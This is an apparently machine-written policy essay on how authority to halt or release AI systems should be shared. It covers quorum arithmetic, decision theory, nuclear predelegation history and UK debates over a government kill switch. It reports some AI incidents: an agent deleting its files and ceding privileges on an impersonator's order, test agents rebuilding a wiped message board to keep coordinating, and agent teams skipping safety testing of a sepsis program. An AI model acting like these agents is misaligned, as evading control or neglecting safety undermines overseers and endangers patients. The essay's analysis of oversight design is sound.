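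Each additional holder is also another person to impersonate. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Perez therefore wants every stop command to carry proof of who sent it and of their right to order that particular stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend publishing a list of who holds which power, which makes officials easier to question, but they acknowledge that it also shows attackers whom to threaten. The damage is usually worse if the attacker gains the authority to change the AI, since tampering can go unnoticed.

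Finally, a halt may stop only part of the activity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that stopping one copy of a system ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. OpenAI had this problem in 2026 with agents it was testing. It rebuilt a service they had been misusing and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

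This is a reason not to rely on goodwill, but it isn't really an argument for sole control, because a single authority would face the same scattered machinery. When the Conficker computer worm spread from 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and others formed a voluntary coalition to contain it. One participant later said that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez's plan would fix that by letting a public agency order all the parties to stop at once. But if only one agency can give the order, an attacker who disables it can still prevent a coordinated halt.

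## Two further answers: separate rules for halting and releasing, or no emergency switch

One answer is to use different rules for different powers over an AI system. Any of several parties could halt the system alone, but several of them would have to agree before anyone released or restarted it. Another answer is for governments to have no emergency switch, which is the position the British government took in September 2026.

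### Easy to halt, hard to release

The case for separate rules for halting and releasing is that a company can usually undo a needless halt, but nobody can recall published weights. It therefore makes sense to halt on a slight suspicion and to release only when nearly certain that release is safe.

How slight depends on the stakes. Suppose a needless halt costs the travel company $1,000, and leaving a faulty agent running all night costs $99,000. If the chance of a fault is p, halting costs $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, and not halting costs $99,000 × p. These are equal when p is 1%, so the duty manager should halt the agent whenever p is higher. In general, the threshold is H / (H + M), where H is the cost of a needless halt and M is the cost of a missed one. The same method gives a much stricter test for release. If holding back a safe model costs $1 million and releasing a dangerous one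 costs $999 million, the developer should release only when the chance of danger is below 0.1%.

One employee's worry is often enough to raise the estimated chance of a fault above 1%. Getting the estimated chance of danger below 0.1% takes far more evidence, and asking several independent reviewers is one way to collect it. This is why halting has a one-can-act rule and release has a quorum rule. Restarting counts as a release because a hasty restart brings the danger back if the halt was justified.

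Factories and oil rigs have used lopsided rules like this for years. At Toyota, any assembly-line worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader. If the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that worker's station, the line stops. US offshore drilling rules let anyone on a rig stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides that the danger has passed.

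These precedents are encouraging, but the workers have advantages that an AI company's staff may lack. They stand next to what they stop, and a colleague can check their judgement within minutes. Stopping a car line also rarely hurts anyone.

Forethought's proposed international AI project roughly follows this design, giving each founding country's leader a kill switch and requiring a quorum for release. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), proposed by a Labour MP, would let one British minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The data centre could resume work only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. This also makes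 restarting harder than halting, but the amendment gives no one else the power to order a shutdown if the minister is out of reach.

### When stopping does the damage

Halting a system can do irreversible harm when lives depend on it. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware to disable the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death. The case did not involve an AI system, but a hospital that relied on an AI agent to process its tests would face the same danger if the agent were halted.

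Other losses can be just as permanent. In the June debate on the government bill that Sobel wanted to amend, one MP said a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover had cost the carmaker and its suppliers £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A power grid could take days to recover if the software that balances it suddenly stopped. A military unit that uses AI to spot incoming drones could be hit in the few minutes before someone restores the service.

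In all these cases H, the harm from a needless halt, is much higher. If a needless halt would do as much harm as a missed one, the threshold for halting is 50%, and one person's suspicion is no longer enough.

An easy halt also helps saboteurs and blackmailers. Suppose any of five people can stop an AI system that hospitals depend on, and three of the five must agree to restart it. A criminal who bribes or threatens one of them can stop the system, or demand money for leaving it alone. That person will then refuse to approve a restart, so the criminal need only make two of the other four unreachable to keep the system off. If restarting required all five, that one refusal would be enough to keep it off.

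This is a serious problem because the scheme relies on the claim that a mistaken halt is easy to undo, and requiring a quorum to restart makes it harder to undo.

### Narrow and temporary halts

The usual reply is that a halt doesn't have to stop everything or last long. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, who thinks of a kill switch as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. For example, a hospital could cut off its agent's internet access but let it go on sorting blood tests. Most lawmakers have not been so specific. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

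Legislators in California had already noticed that shutdowns can do harm. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when doing so. A comment in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to require "government-accessible kill switches", but the bill left control of the shutdown with the developer. The bill also gave no method for weighing the harm of disrupting a hospital against the danger of leaving a model running, and a developer may not know which hospitals use its model.

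Time limits help as well. Under both Anthropic's framework and Perez's plan, an emergency order would lapse unless someone renewed or upheld it. A blackmailer has less to gain if the worst outcome is a six-hour interruption. Sobel's amendment sets no expiry date. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, which is quick for Parliament but a long wait for a patient who needs a test result. If the government switched systems off itself to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

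Letting a halt expire automatically is risky when the controllers are under attack. Suppose a halt lapses after 48 hours unless a judge renews it. If the judge doesn't respond, the system can restart instead of staying stopped, so an attacker who wants a dangerous system running again only has to keep the judge out of reach for 48 hours.

A better design would restore a few essential functions automatically and keep everything else off until a quorum approved a restart. Someone would have to work out beforehand which functions people cannot do without, and test whether those functions can run safely on their own. This would take a lot of work, but without it, whoever halts the system would have to guess which functions are essential and whether they are safe to run.

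### The case against a government switch

After the Commons debate, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the switch was necessary but limited, and encouraged the House of Lords to take up the amendment. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version as a "democratically accountable" last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

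The government rejected the idea on September 11, 2026. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", mainly because blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Parliament could still consider the legislation but was unlikely to pass it without the government's support, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more alarmed about AI than the Cabinet Office, also thought a British switch would do little, because superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

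This is a strong objection to relying on a British switch to prevent dangerous AI in general. It is weaker in the emergency Sobel describes, where AI running in a data centre is damaging British networks. If the data centre is near London, a minister could have it shut down. If it is in Virginia, a British order could only block British users' access, which would not stop an agent there from attacking a hospital in Leeds. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, made a distinction similar to Hall's. He said a worldwide shutdown would be "almost impossible", but a local one can be as simple as unplugging a cable, and he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

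The rejection may not be final. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that, three days earlier, the government had declined to support a ban on developing superintelligence but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was asking other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). An international agreement would better address the problem of models running elsewhere, if enough countries signed it and kept to it.

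### The switch as a target

Other critics think a switch would itself be dangerous. The title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is an extreme statement of that view. The more ordinary security argument is that an enemy would want a mechanism that works quickly, remotely, and even if the system's operators object or have lost their passwords, and an emergency switch has to do all of this to be useful. Building one into every important AI system would also give attackers a single thing to look for.

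In the Hansard debate, the chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled whole public transport networks. This was a possibility, not an attack, but hackers have exploited official access before. In 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

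The strength of this objection depends on how the switch works. A button in a ministry that turns off servers directly gives attackers a new way in. Ordering the data centre's staff to turn off the servers is less risky, because although someone could forge the order, the staff can call back to check. Sobel's amendment relies mainly on orders. It would require secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises, which should make a forgery easier to spot. But it would also allow regulations letting the minister switch systems off directly if an operator seemed to be breaking the rules, so part of the objection still applies.

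### Countries that use other people's models

Most countries have to worry about a switch that someone else controls. When the US stop order of June 2026 took Anthropic's newest models away from British users, the British government spent days asking Washington for an exemption. One source put its chances at zero, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. NEPIC's guide for businesses, *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, treats a sudden cut-off as something companies now have to plan for. Britain also depends on American companies for cloud computing. The chair of the Commons science committee told MPs in the Hansard debate that Amazon and Microsoft together have an estimated 70% to 80% of the British cloud market.

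A British halt power would not help with this, because a country that fears losing a model needs a guarantee that the model will keep running. The title of ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* suggests that Britain would also have to rely less on foreign technology. Until it does, the American switch will remain in place even if Britain gives up its own.

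Published weights limit every version of the switch, because a developer cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded. Sobel's approach would reach somewhat further than an order to a developer, since a minister could shut down a British data centre regardless of who made the models running there. It would not stop a small model on a laptop, or a large one in a country that ignored the request. Criminals who expect a halt can choose models it would not reach, so the burden would fall mostly on law-abiding users.

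### A power that already exists

The main reply to all these critics is that developers can already cut off their users. A company that controls the servers can cut their power or disconnect them from the network, as experts told Hall, and Anthropic did cut off the users of its newest models in June. The choice is therefore about who governs this ability, and refusing to create a government switch leaves it with the companies and with any government that can put enough pressure on them.

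Vermeer pointed out to Hall that a developer left with that power has little incentive to stop its own system, because a shutdown disrupts its business and helps its competitors. An official would not lose those sales. But a company that controls its own switch can question a bad order, or go to court before obeying it, and a law that demands immediate obedience takes that chance away. The reply is right that the power exists, but whether it would be better to make it easier for a government to use depends on the conditions attached.

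### Where the positions part

People on all sides want someone to stop dangerous AI systems and leave useful ones running. Much of their disagreement is about facts, and the facts may differ for halting, changing and releasing a system.

Supporters of sole authority expect extra holders to cause needless halts, while supporters of shared authority expect extra reviewers to catch bad releases. Both could be right, since one claim is about halting and the other is about releasing. The two sides also disagree about whether spare holders and permissions given in advance would keep control in legitimate hands after an attack removes the leaders, or would leave subordinates acting on orders that no longer make sense.

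The people with formal power may also not hold the real power. A law or a company's charter can name a minister or a board while the engineers take instructions from someone else, and then sharing the formal title protects very little. Even someone whom everyone obeys may be unable to halt the AI, because copies of it are abroad or nobody knows where the agents are running.

Any scheme that needs several people to agree assumes they can reach one another, prove who they are and decide in time. If the technology they use to do this is slow or easy to steal, the case for a single authority is stronger.

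## Does spreading authority reduce mistakes or multiply them?

Spreading authority can do either, depending on how many people must agree to use a power. If any one of them can use it alone, wrong uses become more likely and missed uses less likely. Requiring most or all of them to agree has the opposite effect. Simple probability calculations show how large these effects are, and how much of the benefit is lost when the holders tend to fail at the same time.

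### Counting the mistakes

Suppose n people hold a power and at least k of them must act before it takes effect. When k is 1, this is a one-can-act rule, and when k is 2 or more, it is a quorum rule. The holders can fail by not acting when they should, or by acting when they should not, as in a needless halt or a dangerous release.

Let a be the chance that any one holder wrongly decides to act. If the holders decide independently, the number who do so, X, follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance of a wrong action is then:

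P(X ≥ k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

To act when needed, a holder must survive the attack and then make the right decision. Let d be the chance that the attack puts a holder out of reach, and b the chance that a holder who is still reachable fails to act. Each holder then acts with probability (1 − d)(1 − b). The number who act, Y, is also binomial, and the chance of a missed action is P(Y < k).

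Suppose there are five holders, with a = 1%, b = 10% and d = 20%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for people who control AI systems. Each holder acts when needed with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so a sole holder fails to act 28% of the time. Under a one-of-five rule, a needed action is missed only if all five fail to act, which has a probability of 0.28^5, or 0.17%. But the chance that at least one of the five acts wrongly is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

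| Rule | Wrong action, in ordinary times | Missed action, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 28% |
| One of five | 4.9% | 0.17% |
| Two of five | 0.098% | 2.4% |
| Three of five | 0.00099% | 13.8% |
| Five of five | almost nil | 80.7% |

Requiring two of five holders to agree is safer than having a sole holder, against both error and attack, so with these numbers the usual trade-off between the two is not a reason to keep one person in charge. Requiring all five to agree is nearly useless under attack.

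### Choosing the number who must agree

The best rule depends on how much each mistake costs and how often there is a chance to make it. In the travel company example, a needless halt costs $1,000 and leaving a faulty agent running all night costs $99,000. Requiring two of five to call a halt, instead of one of five, cuts needless halts by 4.8 percentage points, which saves about $48 on each ordinary night. It also raises missed halts by 2.2 points, which costs about $2,190 on each faulty night. The one-of-five rule is therefore cheaper only if the agent goes wrong more often than about once in 47 nights.

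Even that comparison overstates the benefit of the one-can-act rule, because it assumes an attack on every faulty night. If nobody is attacking, d is zero, and the holders miss a needed halt 0.001% of the time under one of five and 0.046% under two of five. Both rates are tiny, but the gap in needless halts is as large as before. The case for letting one person halt a system alone therefore depends mainly on attacks and on the time it takes to find a second person. This arithmetic leaves out that delay, which depends partly on the technology, such as keys that work only when several holders combine them.

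The case for a larger quorum is stronger for a release. In the earlier example, holding back a safe model costs $1 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $999 million. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, three of five is the cheapest rule, even with the attack rates in the table. If there are nine safe models for every dangerous one, two of five is slightly cheaper.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) used the same binomial formula to study committees that approve or reject projects. They found that a simple majority is best in one special case, where members make both kinds of error equally often and a randomly chosen project is worth nothing on average. The committee should require more agreement if bad projects are common or costly, or if its members approve too easily, and less if its members tend to reject good projects.

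They also found that a larger committee needs a larger quorum, although the quorum should grow by less than the committee does. This is a reason not to keep adding people under a rule that lets any one of them act. If 50 employees can each halt an agent and each has a 1% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of a needless halt is 39%. A company might sensibly let any one of three people act, but require at least two to agree when fifty people hold the power.

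### How the rule changes people's judgement

These calculations keep each person's error rates fixed, but people may become more or less careful depending on who else has to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways to organise a pair of reviewers. In what they call a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project. In a hierarchy, the first reviewer passes approved projects to the second, who must also accept them.

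If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 2p − p² and a hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree, so the choice between the two depends only on what should happen to projects with mixed reviews. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

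Sah and Stiglitz then let the reviewers choose their own standards. Reviewers in a polyarchy become stricter, because nobody checks what they accept and the other reviewer has already rejected some of the projects they see. In a hierarchy, each reviewer can be more lenient because the other also checks. This can change which arrangement is better. With fixed standards, a worse set of projects favours the hierarchy, but in one example where the reviewers adjusted their standards, the polyarchy did better when most projects were bad.

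The same adjustment could weaken a quorum for releasing AI. An executive who knows that two colleagues must also approve a model may sign without reading the test results. Suppose this raises each person's chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model from 1% to 10%. The chance that at least three of five approve it is then 0.86%, only slightly lower than the 1% chance for one careful person. Real officials may not adjust their standards as rationally as the reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model, but it would be risky to assume that they will be just as careful when more signatures are required.

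A one-can-act rule has the opposite weakness, the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains it with a model in which everyone wants what is best for all. Each person estimates the value of an action, with a random error equally likely to be too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, adding people raises the chance that someone overestimates its value enough to act.

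Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. These rates are far higher than those in the table because the harm here is only as large as a typical error. If the true value were −3, the chance with five people would be less than 1%. The risk depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors, so someone may well go ahead with even a terrible release if nobody has a good way to measure the danger.

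The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree, because the most pessimistic person decides and good actions fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Letting people undo one another's actions doesn't remove the problem. They may waste effort reversing mistakes or keep overriding each other, which could happen if one official kept halting an AI system and another kept restarting it.

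Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. People can pool their evidence before deciding, although this takes time and may spread dangerous information. Each person can also correct for the curse individually: if their decision matters only because all the others have declined, they should treat those refusals as evidence against acting. In one version of the model, a sole decision-maker should go ahead on any positive estimate of the action's value, but each of four should do so only if their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the estimation error.

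The remaining remedy is to give the decision to the group or to one of its members. In the model, a majority vote does nearly as well as perfect knowledge. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, since only one estimate would count, but nothing would protect the group from that person's mistakes. Sole authority removes the unilateralist's curse in much the same way, by relying on one person's judgement.

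*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would probably have refused. But they add that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much. The objection is somewhat persuasive for halting an AI system or reporting a danger, but much less so for publishing a dangerous model's weights, where one mistake could outweigh many successes.

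### When one event disables everyone

All the rates in the table depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single event disables all five, such as the failure of a server they all depend on. The chance of a missed action under one of five is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0017, or about 5.2%, thirty times the original 0.17%. Adding five more holders who depend on the same server would lower it only to 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to 2.7%, so separating the existing holders would prevent far more missed actions than appointing new ones.

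Aircraft designers have run into the same problem. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The plane had three hydraulic systems so that it could survive losing one or two, but fragments of the engine cut all three and left the crew unable to steer normally.

A quorum also protects less well against wrong action when one cause can mislead several holders at once. If a forged report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling all five holders, the chance of a wrong action when three of five must agree rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. Similarly, five reviewers who rely on the same AI model to test a new system could all make the same mistake.

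After the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to calls for more guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. One danger is a common cause of failure, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and each new hire adds another chance of employing one. Another is shirking, where each guard leaves the work to the others. A third is overcompensation, where people feel safer and so take more risks. For example, an AI company might give its agents more freedom because five people can stop them, and lose some of the safety it had gained.

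In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes everyone 15 percentage points less effective. Together, two guards are 84% effective, but five are 56% effective and six are useless.

Bunn's published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), showed how much this result depends on the assumptions. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards are 92% effective, and if the reduction is 5%, they are 99% effective. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right, and that a collapse at six guards was implausible because many sites had large guard forces.

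Bunn also gave reasons why numbers might help. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also ensure that nobody does a critical job alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty probably is not. This last point does not apply to a one-can-act rule, because it lets a single corrupt holder act without anyone else's agreement.

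*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. Common causes could make extra guards harmful, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not produce the effect. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so Bunn's question about the real size of the effects remains open. Bunn suggested measuring them with mock attacks. A company could similarly test the people who can halt its AI by running drills that put some of them out of reach, although people who know they are in a drill may be unusually alert.

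### Waiting for someone else

Shirking could also make b, the chance that a reachable holder fails to act, rise with the number of holders. In the example, b would have to rise from 10% to about 72% before one of five did no better than a sole holder under attack. For two of five, the limit is about 46%. But there is evidence that people and AI systems sometimes fail this often.

In the escalator death described earlier, at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, more than a dozen commuters walked past the man, according to Albany Advertiser's *Escalator accident*. Perez adds that two people briefly pulled at him and moved on, and that nobody called for help for about twenty minutes.

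If twelve riders had each independently had a 10% chance of failing to press the button, the chance of all twelve failing would have been one in a trillion. For that outcome to be as likely as not, each would have needed a 94% chance of failing. Something must have made nearly all of them unlikely to act. They may have expected someone else to help, but they may also not have noticed the button or known they were allowed to use it. The transit authority seems to have thought people didn't know about the button or that they could use it, because it responded by telling the public that anyone can press it, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*.

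On July 31, a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station, and a fellow rider pressed the button (Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026)). She escaped with a hand injury. The publicity after the death may have helped, but the rider was also just ahead of her (WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026)). Two incidents are too few to show how often bystanders act, and the death attracted attention because so many people had failed to act.

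Unlike these riders, officials with the power to halt an AI system know that they have it, can train for emergencies, and can lose their jobs for doing nothing. The danger, though, may be much harder to recognise than a man trapped in an escalator. The case is good evidence that a clearly marked control and permission to use it are not always enough, but it is little help in estimating how often trained officials would fail.

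*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from AI agents. It compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models and usually running each arrangement about 30 times. Each team had eight coders and one project manager that divided up the work.

In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

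For three of the models, the teams' programs were much less safe than those of single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A more capable model is therefore not reliably better or worse in a team.

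Much of the sepsis gap seems to have come from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. This statistical association does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

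The remedies that Srinivasan and colleagues tried are more useful for designing shared authority. They told every coder in some teams that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, which resembles a one-can-act rule. They also tried having agents review one another's work and requiring coders to refer their concerns to the manager. None of these remedies reliably closed the gap.

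Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked better, raising the average sepsis score 26 points above an ordinary team's, although results were uneven for two of the models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious but no more likely to test the program.

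People may not respond to a title as these agents did, and officials' careers, reputations and consciences may lead them to act without one. The agents were also changing a program, rather than deciding whether to halt a running system or release a new one. Still, the result supports the earlier suggestion that one person should be responsible for watching a system even when several can stop it. The other coders could still edit the program after the appointment, so the teams gained a clear owner without anyone losing power.

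However, nobody attacked these teams or removed the safety lead halfway through. A team that lost a lead it had come to rely on might have done no better than one that never had a lead. A company that names one person to watch its agents should therefore also name a successor who takes over automatically if that person stops responding.

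## Did predelegated nuclear authority make accidents or decapitation more likely?

Nobody can measure either effect with confidence. From the 1950s, American presidents secretly gave a few senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach the White House. No commander is known to have abused this permission, and no enemy ever tested it by killing a president. But it put more people in a position to start a nuclear war. Because it was secret, it probably did little to discourage an attack on Washington, although such arrangements may make leaders feel less hurried in a crisis.

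### From one president to seven commanders

The president took sole authority over American nuclear weapons almost from the start, to restrain the armed forces. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his explicit permission. This became written policy in 1948, according to *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019), a paper on whether one person should hold the power to use nuclear weapons. That July, defence officials asked Truman for custody of the bombs, which a civilian agency was holding. He refused, telling them that "this isn't a military weapon", according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020) by William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, a private research group that gets government documents declassified.

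The government relaxed civilian custody of nuclear weapons "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department. The president kept the authority to order an attack, but officers now had the physical ability to carry one out.

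Dwight Eisenhower, Truman's successor, began predelegating in the mid-1950s with air defence. Commanders might have only minutes to fire nuclear weapons at approaching Soviet bombers, so Eisenhower let them fire without asking him. They could attack only military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, according to a 1964 White House summary released to the National Security Archive. Eisenhower considered such attacks "a very much less serious matter" than using nuclear weapons near cities.

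In May 1957, Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation, and officials spent the next three years turning it into detailed orders. According to Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, up to seven commanders held this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They included the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, and the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles.

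Under the orders, the head of SAC was to attack the Soviet Union if Soviet strategic forces struck the United States and nobody could reach the president. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, the commander there could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory. In both cases, the commander first had to do everything he could to consult the president without risking the loss of his forces. His authority ended as soon as he could communicate with the president or a successor.

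The orders also ruled out a nuclear response to minor clashes (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). But they mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

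Eisenhower knew that loose wording was dangerous, so he tightened the draft orders himself. He said that giving the power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the orders, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles still expected a leak, and feared that allies would then restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces.

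Eisenhower also insisted that commanders not pass the power further down without his specific approval, but at least one may have done so anyway. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960 as a RAND Corporation analyst, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the commander there had given similar authority to subordinates, partly because radio contact often failed. If so, officials in Washington didn't know how many people could start a nuclear war.

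John F. Kennedy learned of the arrangement from Eisenhower the day before taking office and left it in place. According to Burr, he did not want to overturn a major military decision by the general who had commanded the D-Day landings. Lyndon Johnson approved a revised version, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964. When his opponent Barry Goldwater raised the subject in that year's election campaign, Johnson denied that the authority existed. His national security adviser urged him to make a statement, but he never corrected the record.

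The worst flaw in the orders lasted until October 1968. If the president was dead or missing during an attack, they called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). A 1961 estimate for an earlier war plan was that a full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country that had attacked, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. He agreed the next day.

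This is a general problem with permission given in advance, because whoever grants it has to guess what the emergency will be. Nothing in the 1968 notes suggests that any commander was untrustworthy, but even a perfectly obedient one could have destroyed a country that had done nothing.

In 1976, the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions. Whether any survive is not public.

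### Locks, keys and aircraft

Around 1960, the physical controls on some American nuclear weapons were very weak. In December 1960, members of a congressional committee touring NATO bases found allied fighter planes loaded with American nuclear bombs and a single American sentry guarding them. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, officially called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

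Coded locks strengthen "never" because a thief or rogue crew cannot use a weapon without the code, but they weaken "always" because a loyal crew that cannot obtain the code cannot use it either. Wellerstein notes that military commanders sometimes resisted technical controls for this reason. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, later claimed that SAC had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch, but the Air Force denied it.

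Feaver and Geers explain that the locks also conflict with predelegation. A commander who is supposed to act after losing contact with Washington must already have everything needed to give a valid order, including the codes. He can therefore give an unauthorised order that looks valid to everyone below him. Locks reduce the number of people who can misuse a weapon from all those who handle it to the few who hold the codes, but they do not restrain those few.

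Two-person rules apply lower in the chain of command. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. This counts as one vote, and a launch normally requires votes from two of the squadron's five centres. If only one centre votes, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the order.

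This is a two-of-five quorum that becomes a one-of-five rule if the other centres stay silent. It strengthens "never" in peacetime, when the other crews can object, and preserves "always" if an attack has destroyed them. Wellerstein suggests a similar rule for political leaders, with shared authority reverting to one person under conditions set beforehand. An enemy would then have less reason to kill one of the holders. But an enemy, or a rogue crew with outside help, might also be able to silence the other centres. And these officers only check whether an order is genuine, so they don't protect against a genuine but foolish order.

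Airborne command posts were meant to ensure that someone survived an attack to give the launch order. By 1960, SAC considered its communications highly vulnerable, and planning had begun for a command post in the air. From February 1961 to July 1990, SAC kept at least one such plane in the air at all times, with a general on board. This made retaliation more certain without giving the crews below any more freedom. But if the leaders on the ground were dead, the general could order a strike only if he already had permission and the codes, so the planes depended on some form of predelegation.

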